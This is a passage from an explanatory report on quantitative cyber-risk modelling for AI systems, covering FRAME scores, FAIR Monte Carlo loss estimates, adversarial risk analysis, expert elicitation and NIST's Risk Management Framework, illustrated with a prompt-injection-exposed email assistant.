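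The intended formula is probably 1 minus this product, the form the paper uses to combine digital and physical attacks. That formula correctly gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the two attacks. The software may well use it, since the shop's owners were most worried about integrity and the integrity attacks scored highest. But anyone who programs FRAME from the paper will rank the most harmful attacks too low.

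Because FRAME rescales feasibility, every score is relative to the other attacks on the list. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Their logarithms are evenly spaced, so the rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. If a control makes all three attacks ten times less feasible, the company is much safer, but its scores don't change because the rescaled values are still 1, 0.5 and 0. This ignores the effect of a tiny constant that FRAME adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

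The least feasible attack also gets a final score of 0 however harmful it would be, even if it is only slightly harder than the rest. Adding a fourth attack with a feasibility of 0.0005 raises the third attack's value from 0 to 0.33, although the third attack itself hasn't changed. Scores also can't be compared across systems, so the satellite system's top score of 7.389 doesn't mean the satellites are at greater risk than the shop.

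The success rates also have weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so a system that processes text may have few close matches. The averages combine rates from studies that allowed different numbers of attempts and defined success differently.

The experts' ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The experts had already seen FRAME's ranking when they rated it, and people tend to find reasons to support a plausible answer they have been shown. They also answered as a group, so there was one opinion per system instead of three. The system owners had supplied the answers FRAME used to calculate its scores, so their agreement with the ranking partly reflects their own input.

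In a stronger test, the experts would rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's results. In another, they would rate the real ranking and a shuffled one without knowing which was which. If they also gave the shuffled ranking 9 out of 10, the original rating would mean very little. Shapira and colleagues didn't compare any scores with records of real attacks, though such records are sparse and they might have struggled to find enough.

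### Counting a success rate twice

Shapira and colleagues show how FRAME could account for a control, using adversarial retraining as an example. This means training the model again on examples of attacks. They multiply the old risk score by the success rate that published studies report after retraining. For the shop, they use a rate of 30%, so the top attack's score becomes

5.984 × 0.3 = 1.795.

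The second attack's score falls to 1.678. Retraining doesn't affect the other three attacks, so the timing attack moves into first place with 2.849, and the two integrity attacks drop to fourth and fifth.

But the original 5.984 already includes the success rate before retraining, so this step applies the new rate on top of the old one. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time and retraining makes no difference. FRAME would still multiply the attack's score by 0.6, so retraining would appear to remove 40% of the risk.

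FRAME should instead replace the old rate with the new one:

new score = old score × (new rate ÷ old rate).

Shapira and colleagues don't give the old rate for the shop, but if the attack has only one execution mode, the score sets limits on it. Feasibility and impact can't exceed 1, so a score of 5.984 requires an old success rate of at least 59.84%. It can't be more than 100%. The corrected score therefore lies between

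5.984 × 0.3 ÷ 1 = 1.80 and 5.984 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5984 = 3.00.

The three attacks that retraining doesn't affect score between 2.682 and 2.849, which is inside this range. After retraining, the top attack does fall below all three if its old success rate was above about 67%, but it still ranks above them if that rate was below about 63%. The same calculation gives the second attack a range of 1.68 to 3.00. A company that relied on the published scores might focus on processing delays while manipulated reviews remained its biggest problem.

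### What the scores are good for

The questions people answer when using most of these methods are more useful than the resulting numbers. To complete FRAME's questionnaire, the shop's staff have to consider whether a buyer can see how the model ranked a review. An attack tree shows which routes a control leaves open. CVSS gives security teams a shared shorthand for describing a flaw.

A score can also help a company decide what to investigate first. If it can test only five of 50 listed attacks, testing five of the highest-scoring ones is probably better than choosing at random, provided that it also checks for threats that are unlikely but could ruin it. The company could then replace the guesses behind those scores with measured success rates and its own estimates of loss. To do this, it needs to have kept the inputs, because nobody can recover the success rate or the impact from a score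 of 5.984.

An assessor can reasonably compare a system's scores before and after a change if the version of the scoring method, the list of attacks and the definitions stay the same. The scores are still ordinal, so the company shouldn't add them up across systems or use them to set a budget. Both uses require an estimate in dollars, which methods such as Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) aim to provide.

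## Estimating loss as a probability distribution

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) describes the risk from one kind of attack by two quantities: how often it causes a loss and how much each loss costs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call FAIR the most mature attempt so far to bring an actuary's methods to cyber risk. The analyst splits both quantities into parts that someone can count, test or sensibly estimate. For the company assistant, with invented figures, the parts might be:

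| Factor in FAIR | Meaning | Company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often possible attackers reach the system | 400,000 outside emails a year |
| Probability of action | Share of contacts that are attacks | 1 in 2,000 |
| Threat event frequency | Contact frequency × probability of action | 200 attempts a year |
| Susceptibility | Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% |
| Loss event frequency | Threat event frequency × susceptibility | One successful attack a year |
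| Primary loss | The company's direct costs | $20,000 for investigation and repair |
| Secondary loss | Costs that arise from other people's reactions | 10% chance of a $300,000 lawsuit, or $30,000 on average |
| Loss magnitude | Primary loss + average secondary loss | $50,000 per success |

Some descriptions of FAIR call susceptibility "vulnerability", although it is a probability and not a weakness.

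Multiplying the number of attempts per year by the success rate and the loss per success gives an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A FAIR analyst instead states each factor as a range, so the estimated loss is also a range. Peters and Eian (2026) point out in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* that FAIR doesn't prescribe a complete procedure for collecting an organisation's data or choosing the shape of each distribution, so two competent analysts could both follow FAIR and reach very different answers.

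### A worked estimate

Suppose the company is 90% sure of each of the following, with a 5% chance of a value below the range and 5% above it:

- Attackers will make 20 to 2,000 attempts a year.
- Between 0.05% and 5% of attempts will succeed.
- A success will cost $5,000 to $500,000 on average.

These ranges are very wide, but a company with no logs, tests or valuations of its files could hardly justify narrower ones.

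Multiplying the three low ends gives $50 a year, and multiplying the three high ends gives $50 million. That range is far too wide. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three exceed their high ends is only 1 in 8,000. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by trying many combinations:

1. Draw one random value of each input from its distribution.
2. Multiply the three values to get an expected annual loss.
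3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% range.

Three draws might look like this:

| Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.2% | $30,000 | $20,400 |
| 90 | 1.5% | $210,000 | $283,500 |
| 1,100 | 0.4% | $12,000 | $52,800 |

The company gives each input a lognormal distribution, which means the input's logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. This suits a quantity that can't be negative and that the company knows only to within some factor. The median of each input is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range, which gives 200 attempts, 0.5% and $50,000.

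Multiplying independent lognormal quantities gives another lognormal quantity, so in this case the company can check the simulation by hand. Each input's high end is 100 times its low end, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation of each input's logarithm is therefore

σ = ln(100) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.40.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the logarithm of the expected annual loss has a standard deviation of

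σ_total = √3 × 1.40 ≈ 2.42.

The results are:

- median = 200 × 0.005 × $50,000 = $50,000
- 90% range = $50,000 ÷ 54 to $50,000 × 54, or about $930 to $2.7 million, where 54 is e^(1.645 × 2.42)
- mean = $50,000 × e^(2.42² ÷ 2) ≈ $945,000

A lognormal distribution can produce success rates above 100%, so the program should cap them at 100%. Here the cap affects about one draw in 13,000 and lowers the mean by about 0.3%.

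The mean is 19 times the median because a few draws are very large. The top 1% of draws account for more than half of the mean, which makes it hard to estimate by simulation. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the mean is about 19%, so estimates from two runs of the same model could easily differ by $250,000. The median would be accurate to about 3% with the same number of draws. A million draws reduce the error in the mean to about 2%.

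### Using the distribution to make decisions

The simulation also gives the chance that the expected annual loss is above any chosen amount:

| Amount | Chance that the expected annual loss is higher |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 75% |
| $100,000 | 39% |
| $1 million | 11% |
| $10 million | 1.4% |

Suppose a mail filter costs $40,000 a year and halves the success rate. On average it saves about $470,000, but it saves more than it costs in only 42% of draws. A company that can absorb its losses should still buy it, because the large savings in some draws outweigh the wasted money in others. A risk score of 20 out of 25 wouldn't be enough to make this comparison.

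The manager should also check whether impossibly large losses inflate the mean. A company that would be bankrupt after losing $10 million can't lose $50 million, but some draws are that high. Capping the expected annual loss at $10 million in every draw reduces the mean to about $530,000. The filter is still worth buying, but a control that cost $600,000 and removed nearly all the risk would no longer be worth its price.

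The distribution describes the company's uncertainty about its average loss per year. It doesn't forecast next year's loss, which also depends on luck. If the company knew that it faced exactly 200 attempts with a 0.5% chance each, it would expect one success a year, but about 37% of years would have none. To simulate actual years, the program also has to draw the number of successful attacks and the cost of each. With the company's wide ranges, about 41% of simulated years have no successful attack. The mean loss across all simulated years is still $945,000, so the years with a successful attack have a higher average loss.

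A company setting aside reserves needs this second kind of simulation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) simulate only uncertainty about averages. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates the risk when rare losses are extremely large, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

### Which input to measure first

The three inputs contribute equally to the width of the result because their ranges are equally wide in relative terms. If one input had a thousandfold range and the others had tenfold ranges, the first would contribute 82% of the variance of the logarithm, and measuring the other two more precisely would hardly narrow the result. Murray and colleagues recommend the same kind of sensitivity analysis to find the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of an estimate.

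If the inputs have equal ranges, the company should start with the one it can narrow most easily. This is probably the loss per success, because the company can price its own contracts, payments and repairs. It can estimate attempts by checking a sample of its mail, though it will miss some well-hidden ones. The success rate is the hardest to narrow, because results from tests with known attacks may be a poor guide to how often attackers who adapt will succeed.

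The next table assumes that each measurement narrows a hundredfold range to a fourfold range with the same median. For example, the loss per success would then be between $25,000 and $100,000.

| What the company has measured | 90% range of expected annual loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $930 to $2.7 million | $945,000 |
| Loss per success | $1,800 to $1.4 million | $388,000 |
| Loss per success and attempts | $4,100 to $610,000 | $159,000 |
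| All three | $15,000 to $166,000 | $65,000 |

Even if the company knew one input perfectly, the range would still run from about $1,900 to $1.3 million, so it gains little by refining the input it knows best while the other two remain guesses. The means fall in this table only because the medians stay the same. A real measurement might show that a typical successful attack costs $300,000, and the mean could then rise.

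### When the inputs depend on each other

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but attackers may try more often where they succeed more often. Nobody has measured this correlation. If it were a modest 0.5 between the logarithms of attempts and success rate, the median loss would still be $50,000, but the 90% range would widen to between $500 and $5 million, and the mean would more than double to about $2.5 million.

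Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, although this is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations is laborious because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Murray and colleagues leave out the link between an attack's success rate and the number of attackers, though they agree that more people would probably attempt an attack that works more often.

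Tony Cox, the critic of risk matrices, made a more basic objection in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). US officials were using that formula to decide which infrastructure to protect. "Threat" was the likelihood of an attack, "vulnerability" the chance that it would succeed, and "consequence" the resulting harm. Cox objected that the three numbers may be correlated, and that intelligent attackers consider how well each target is defended before choosing one. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends partly on the defender's decisions, so the defender can't treat it as a fixed input to them.

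This mistake can be costly. Suppose the company runs a public chatbot as well as the email assistant. Attackers make 100 attempts a year and earn the same from either system. Attempts succeed 2% of the time against the assistant and 1.5% against the chatbot, so all the attackers choose the assistant. Each success costs the company $100,000. The product formula therefore gives an expected loss of $200,000 for the assistant and nothing for the chatbot, because nobody attacks it.

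The company then buys a filter that reduces the assistant's success rate to 0.2%. With attempts fixed, the formula predicts a saving of $180,000. But the attackers switch to the chatbot, where they cause an expected loss of

100 × 1.5% × $100,000 = $150,000.

The filter actually saves $50,000. If it cost $100,000, it would look like a bargain but lose the company $50,000 a year. Simulating wide ranges for all the inputs wouldn't reveal this, because the error is in the model's structure and not in any one number.

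Attackers don't always switch. Someone who wants a particular contract won't attack a chatbot that has no access to it, and someone who sends the same injection to thousands of companies may never notice this company's filter. The product formula is a reasonable approximation for these attackers but least reliable for skilled ones, who may cause most of the loss.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

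Adversarial risk analysis deals with Cox's objection by estimating the attacker's decision before making the defender's. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, apply it to a company that rents out automated vehicles. For each attack a that an attacker could choose when the company has controls c, they calculate

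Ψ(a, c) = P(success) × U(success) + P(failure) × U(failure),

where U is how much the attacker values the outcome. An attack on a competitor is also an option. The attacker chooses whichever option has the highest Ψ.

The company doesn't know the attacker's beliefs (P) or values (U), so it treats both as random. A program draws them 10,000 times and records the attacker's best choice each time. If attacking the company is the best choice in 3,000 draws, the company has a 30% chance of being the target when that attacker strikes. The company then uses this probability to simulate its own losses, and repeats the process for each set of controls it might buy.

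In the case study, a cyberterrorist group and a criminal gang can attack the company or either of two competitors. Both attackers can try to deceive the vehicles' machine-learning software, for example by altering traffic signs, and the terrorists can also jam wireless signals. Denial-of-service attacks and faulty or malicious updates occur at a rate that doesn't depend on the company's defences.

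The company can buy a firewall, a module that protects the machine-learning software, and a package for patching and scanning. It has a budget of €3,400, and the law requires at least basic insurance. Without new controls, the 95% value at risk is €1.32 million, which means that the company would lose more than that in 5% of simulated years. The average loss in those worst 5% of years is about €1.5 million. Camacho and colleagues found these to be the three best affordable plans:

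| Plan | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Protective module, patching and scanning, basic insurance | €2,300 | €22,835 |
| Firewall, protective module, better insurance | €2,950 | €43,919 |
| Firewall, protective module, basic insurance | €1,800 | €48,186 |

With the best plan, the value at risk falls to €59,520, and 17.4% of simulated years have no loss. Combining all three controls with basic insurance would cost €3,450, which is €50 over budget, so the analysis excludes that combination. An owner who still expects to lose almost €23,000 a year should ask what the extra €50 would buy before accepting the budget limit.

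The gang's choice shows how the method works. It wants to steal customer records worth about €100 each. The inputs give it an average of 330 records from a successful attack on the unprotected company and a 65% chance of success. Ignoring the small cost of possibly being caught, the gang expects to gain

330 × €100 × 65% ≈ €21,500.

The gang expects to gain about €15,000 from attacking a competitor. If the company installs the protective module, the average haul from a successful attack falls to 180 records and the chance of success falls to 15%, so the gang's expected gain from attacking the company falls to €2,700. The gang will then usually attack a competitor. The module therefore reduces both the number of attempts on the company and their success rate. A calculation that assumes a fixed number of attempts would leave out the drop in attempts.

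Diverting an attack doesn't help the gang's next victim, so a regulator should not count it as a reduction in risk. Camacho and colleagues also assume that competitors don't change their defences. If every company installed the module, the gang might return to the first company.

The obvious objection to adversarial risk analysis is that it requires guesses about attackers' aims. In the case study, the terrorists seek notoriety, which the model measures as financial damage plus €6 million for each death. The terrorists expect an attack on the unprotected vehicles' software to kill 25 people on average. Two members of the research team, a cybersecurity expert and a financial planning expert, supplied many of the inputs that didn't come from public sources. The model draws the attackers' values at random, which accounts for some uncertainty but not for the possibility that they want something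 other than notoriety.

The sensitivity results don't show whether the plan would still be best if the gang wanted a ransom instead of records. Camacho and colleagues say they varied several inputs, but they give results only for the company's aversion to risk, and the same plan remained best throughout.

Some of the ordinary inputs also look doubtful. The model uses an average of 32 denial-of-service attacks a year for this one company, but that number comes from an industry-wide count of US transport organisations that reported such attacks in 2022. With the paper's other inputs, these attacks alone would cause about €600,000 a year in direct financial losses before the company adds any controls. If the true rate is one attack every few years, the benefit of the controls is much smaller than reported.

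The product formula also relies on a guess about attackers, because keeping the number of attempts fixed assumes that no attacker will respond to a new control. In adversarial risk analysis, the guesses are at least explicit, so the company can change them and run the model again. If the same control is best whether attackers want money, secrets or disruption, the company doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Otherwise, it knows that its attackers' motives deserve more research.

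### Asking experts for the inputs

When nobody has the data, analysts can ask experts for ranges. The most detailed recent example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine risk models of AI-assisted attacks by criminals and others, such as ransomware. These are not attacks on AI systems, so only the method applies here.

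Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. For one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, the researchers ran a Delphi panel, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors for AI systems at five levels of ability, which came to 50 estimates per round. The process can take weeks or months.

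For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. That confidence can greatly change the mean loss. Suppose an expert gives a plausible range of 20 to 2,000 attempts a year for the company assistant but is only 70% confident in it. With a lognormal distribution, the 90% range is then about 5 to 7,700. If all three ranges in the company's calculation were 70% ranges rather than 90% ranges, the median loss would still be $50,000, but the mean would rise from $945,000 to about $58 million, even with the success rate capped at 100%.

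The results give some reason to be cautious about the experts' confidence. A sensible expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 would be perfect. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third of its size, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1.

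Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers by choosing one expert at random for each draw and taking every input from that person. The final distribution then includes the disagreement between experts without mixing their views within a draw. Suppose one expert thinks the company faces many crude attacks that rarely succeed, and another expects a few skilled attacks that often do. A program that took the number of attempts from the first expert and the success rate from the second would simulate many skilled attacks, which neither expects.

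For the other eight models, the researchers simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and asking it to estimate as each of them. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The simulated experts' estimates also agreed with each other more than the humans' did, perhaps only because they all came from one language model and so weren't independent.

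Agreement with human experts wouldn't show that the simulated experts are right, because nobody knows whether the human experts are right. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when a language model estimates the risks of systems like itself. For attacks on the company assistant, the same model might be both the estimator and the system under attack. A blind spot that makes the model easy to deceive could also make it underestimate how often people will deceive it.

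Murray and colleagues tested one human reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The company could copy this test cheaply, although one reviewer and three errors are too few to show how often reviewers in general would notice a mistake. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage. They publish the figures so that other experts can see precisely where they disagree, which a rating of "high" would not allow.

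### Checking estimates against outcomes

Insurers can check a model of flood losses against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that models of catastrophic AI risk cannot be checked this way because the catastrophes have not happened. They suggest partial substitutes, such as testing whether the conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs and running controlled experiments on single steps of a scenario. They also recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and updating the model when that evidence changes, for example after someone documents a new kind of attack.

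Passing these checks doesn't make a model accurate. If two models use the same mistaken number of attempts, their estimates will agree and both be wrong. Agreement on the order of the options can still be useful. If two models give very different losses but both rank file restrictions above a mail filter, the company could act on that ranking even if it trusted neither total.

Loss estimates for the company assistant are easier to check than estimates for a catastrophe. Hostile emails may arrive every week, so the company can compare its forecast of attempts with the number it finds in a sample of mail. It can check its estimate of how often attacks succeed by running unannounced tests. Only its estimates of rare, very expensive losses will remain almost untested, and in the worked example those losses make up most of the mean.

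Comparing companies that have a control with companies that don't is a less reliable check. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a review of empirical research by Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme, shows how simple comparisons can make security spending appear to increase the rate of compromise. Companies with more to steal may attract more attacks and also spend more on security. In studies that accounted for threats and exposure, measures of security helped explain which organisations were compromised. A comparison of losses with and without mail filters would therefore also need to account for how many hostile emails each company received and what its assistant could access.

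Peters and Eian used 12 weeks of data on 110,924 machines at 23 organisations to estimate each machine's chance of being in a security incident the following week, then tested the estimates against later events. About 90% of the time, their best model gave a higher probability to a machine that later had an incident than to one that didn't. The strongest predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before. Both researchers work for Mnemonic, the security company that supplied the data.

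Two of the other results are less impressive than they look. The model's accuracy was 99.87%, but always predicting "no incident" would have been about as accurate, because only 0.134% of the weekly observations involved an incident. The average calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed rates, was 0.094 percentage points, but giving every machine a probability of zero would have produced an error of only about 0.134 points.

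The study also found that the variance in the number of incidents was about 37 times what it would be if individual risks were independent. For a group of machines with 100 expected incidents, independence gives a standard deviation of about 10, while a variance 37 times larger gives about 61. An analyst who adds up the risks as if they were independent would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a very bad week. An organisation with hundreds of AI assistants on the same underlying model should expect a similar problem, and perhaps a worse one.

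The outcomes that Peters and Eian call "loss events" are reported security incidents. Some may not have been real compromises, and the data leave out compromises that nobody detected. Peters and Eian don't estimate costs or look specifically at attacks on AI. A company could copy their design by predicting which assistants will suffer a confirmed prompt injection next month, but it would first need to collect reliable records of past injections.

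Companies can also score their forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, a common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the company gives a 20% chance of a confirmed theft next quarter, it scores 0.04 if there is no theft and 0.64 if there is one. The average over many quarters only means something next to the average for a simple rival, such as always forecasting last year's rate. For rare events, a forecaster who always says 0% will also get a very good score.

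For quantities, the company can count how often its ranges contain the actual value. Out of 40 forecasts with 90% ranges, about 36 should contain it. If only 24 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the company should widen the ranges in its loss model before it relies on the model's mean.

Checking a model's estimates of rare losses takes far more data. Suppose a model gives each of 100 companies a 1% chance of a major loss this year, and the true chance is 3%. If the losses are independent, there is a 19% chance that at most one company suffers a loss, which would make the model look right. With 1,000 independent companies, the model would predict ten losses and about 30 would occur, so the error would be obvious. But if all 1,000 use the same language model and one attack works on all of them, a year without losses is closer to one independent observation than to 1,000.

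## Using the estimates within the Risk Management Framework

An organisation that has estimated its losses still has to decide whether to run the system. US federal agencies make that decision with the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which NIST describes in Special Publication (SP) 800-37. Most steps of the RMF involve a judgement that estimates of attack probability and dollar losses would improve, although no step requires them.

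### Three frameworks with similar names

NIST publishes two other frameworks that are easy to confuse with the RMF. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) lists outcomes that an organisation's whole security programme should achieve. The AI RMF covers all kinds of AI risk, from unfair decisions to energy use.

| Framework | Purpose | Who must use it | Does it require a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMF | Secure and authorise one information system at a time | Federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | No, it uses ratings of low, moderate and high |
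| CSF | Organise and communicate cybersecurity across an organisation | Federal agencies, under a 2017 executive order; voluntary for others | No, but it calls for a standard method of calculating risk |
| AI RMF | Manage all the risks of AI | Nobody | No, it accepts both measurements and verbal judgements |

The RMF's controls come from a catalogue, SP 800-53, which has 1,000 controls in 20 families according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). NIST describes the RMF as technology neutral, so agencies can apply it to any information system without modification, and says they can use it alongside the AI RMF.

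The AI RMF helps explain why nobody has demanded a number. In it, NIST lists seven difficulties in measuring AI risk:

- Suppliers may measure risk differently from their customers, or not disclose how they measure it.
- New risks emerge that nobody was tracking.
- Experts don't agree on reliable metrics, and people can oversimplify or game the ones they have.
- Results depend on the stage of the life cycle at which someone measures.
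- Laboratory results may differ from results in real use.
- Opaque systems are harder to measure.
- When AI takes over human work, there is often no baseline showing how well people did it.

The estimates lack a baseline for how often the same attacks succeed against people, which is easy to overlook. A clerk who reads suppliers' emails can also fall for false bank details. If 1% of such emails deceive clerks and 0.5% deceive the company's AI assistant, the assistant may reduce the risk of fraud, even though the attack's success rate looks alarming on its own. But the assistant may also increase the risk, because an attacker who finds an email that works can reuse it against every copy of the assistant.

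NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people can't settle how much AI risk is tolerable. NIST is rewriting the document, so it may remove that statement. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions alone wouldn't affect the list of measurement difficulties. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also announces a concept note, released in April 2026, for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

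### Preparing, categorising and selecting controls

Suppose a federal agency installs the same email assistant as the company and starts from the same middle estimates of 200 hostile emails a year, a 0.5% success rate and a loss of $50,000 per success. Its expected loss is then $50,000 a year.

In the prepare step, the agency names the people responsible, decides how much risk it will tolerate and draws the system's boundary. The boundary is harder to draw for AI because the model probably runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier can replace the model without any action by the agency, so the agency needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes. The agency also needs a tolerance that it can compare with an estimate. For example, it might accept at most a 1% chance that its expected annual loss exceeds $1 million. If the agency sets this figure before anyone tests the assistant,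 staff will find it harder to adjust it to fit the results.

Staff categorise the system using the federal standard FIPS 199. They rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic), and the highest rating determines the system's category. The category doesn't depend on likelihood, so this step needs only an estimate of loss magnitude. This step works for AI because a stolen file does the same harm however the thief got it.

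An assistant's category depends on its permissions. If it can search both routine letters and a list of protected witnesses, its category is high, even if nobody ever asks it about witnesses. An administrator could change the category by giving the assistant access to one more folder after the agency has finished the paperwork.

In the select step, staff start with a baseline, a standard set of controls for the system's category, and tailor it. Suppose they are considering two controls that each cost $25,000 a year. A mail filter would cut the success rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, and a file restriction would cut the average loss from $50,000 to $10,000. In the worst case, attackers develop emails that succeed 5% of the time with or without the filter.

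| Controls | Expected annual loss from ordinary emails | Expected annual loss if attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Filter | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| File restriction | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $2,000 | $100,000 |

Against ordinary emails, either control saves $40,000 on its own, but adding the second saves only $8,000 more, which is less than that control costs. The file restriction is the better choice because it still helps if attackers adapt. Staff who checked only the baseline would find both controls listed but no reason to prefer either.

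### Implementing and assessing controls

In the implement step, staff install the controls and describe them in a security plan. Like the record of a test, the plan should list the model's version, tools, standing instructions and permissions. This step requires an estimate of coverage, the share of the assistant's actions that a control applies to. For example, a rule that an employee must approve outgoing email does not stop the assistant from attaching a contract to a calendar invitation.

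An assessor then examines documents, interviews staff and tests whether each control meets its requirement. With AI, a control can meet its requirement and still fail against a new attack. Suppose the agency's plan calls for a filter that scans all incoming mail and updates daily. The assessor confirms that the filter does both and correctly passes it, even though it lets through four in ten of the emails that attackers wrote to evade it.

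The assessment therefore needs an attack success rate, measured with the controls on and by testers who adapt to them. The report should give this rate separately from the finding that the control is in place. An ordinary test is much closer to sufficient for the file restriction, because that is conventional software.

### Accepting the remaining risk

A senior official, called the authorising official, then decides whether the agency may run the system. The official can authorise it, attach conditions or refuse, and may not delegate the decision. Some risk always remains, so authorising a system means accepting that risk on the agency's behalf.

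The official compares the residual risk with the tolerance that the agency's leadership set in the prepare step. Laws and regulations may limit this choice, but NIST doesn't prescribe a level. It does say in the AI RMF that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk.

Suppose the agency's estimate is as uncertain as the company's was before it measured anything. The median expected loss is $50,000 a year, but there is an 11% chance that the true figure exceeds $1 million. If the agency tolerates only a 1% chance of exceeding that amount, the official should refuse, or authorise the assistant only with tighter limits on what it can reach. If measurements narrowed all three inputs to fourfold ranges around the same medians, the chance of exceeding $1 million would fall far below one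 in 10,000, and the official could authorise the assistant without new controls. The agency might therefore do better to pay for measurements before more safeguards, though the measurements could also show that the risk is larger than estimated.

Officials who authorise systems one at a time can overlook losses that occur together. If 40 systems share a model and each has a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million to the same attack, the agency has accepted a 1% annual chance of losing $40 million, though no official made that decision. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST released in October, recommends using registers of technology risks as input to an enterprise-wide risk profile. Such a profile would reveal this combined risk only if each entry named the underlying model and gave the loss in dollars.

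### When to reassess

Agencies have typically granted authorisations for up to three years. They can also use ongoing authorisation, in which the official keeps reviewing the risk as monitoring results arrive. Three years is much too long for the email assistant, whose supplier may replace the model several times in that period. SP 800-37 allows particular events to trigger a new review, and sensible triggers for the assistant would include:

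- The supplier changes the model, or the agency changes its instructions, tools, permissions or data.
- Someone publishes an attack that works on the model or on one of the controls.
- The number of detected attacks, or the success rate in a test, exceeds a limit stated in the authorisation.
- The files that the assistant can reach become more valuable.

In a draft outline of guidance for predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. But NIST also warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, so staff can't tell from the size of a change how much it will affect the model.

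The agency could instead test the assistant every week with the same kinds of hostile email. Suppose it sends 200 test emails a week and normally expects one success. If it raises an alarm at five or more successes, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every five years. If an unannounced update increases the success rate from 0.5% to 5%, the agency has about a 97% chance of noticing in the first week. These figures assume that the emails succeed or fail independently. The test detects changes in the assistant but not new attacks, which testers also need to keep looking for.

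A full reassessment can take weeks, and the agency needs to limit the damage in the meantime. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react. The authorisation could state in advance that the assistant loses access to files whenever the weekly test raises an alarm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and an update of the incident response guidelines, SP 800-61, as future work for the institute. NIST may also revise SP 800-92, its guidance on logs. Agencies would need logs to reconstruct what an assistant read before it acted.

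### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay adapts the controls in SP 800-53 to one kind of system, and agencies apply it in the select step. NIST's concept paper of 14 August 2025, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, proposes overlays for five use cases: generative AI such as assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Agencies don't have to use the overlays.

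AI depends on ordinary computers and networks, and many organisations already have staff and procedures for SP 800-53. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the SP 800-53 controls let people manage AI risks with methods similar to those used for any software.

In January 2026, NIST released the outline for predictive AI, which includes systems that forecast or classify. The two uses it covers are predicting from sensor data when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' résumés. In both, the model could run on the organisation's own computers or a supplier's.

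NIST builds an overlay in three stages. It matches the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the rest to the use case. It assumes the system is in the moderate category and already has the full moderate baseline in place, but has asked readers whether that assumption is reasonable.

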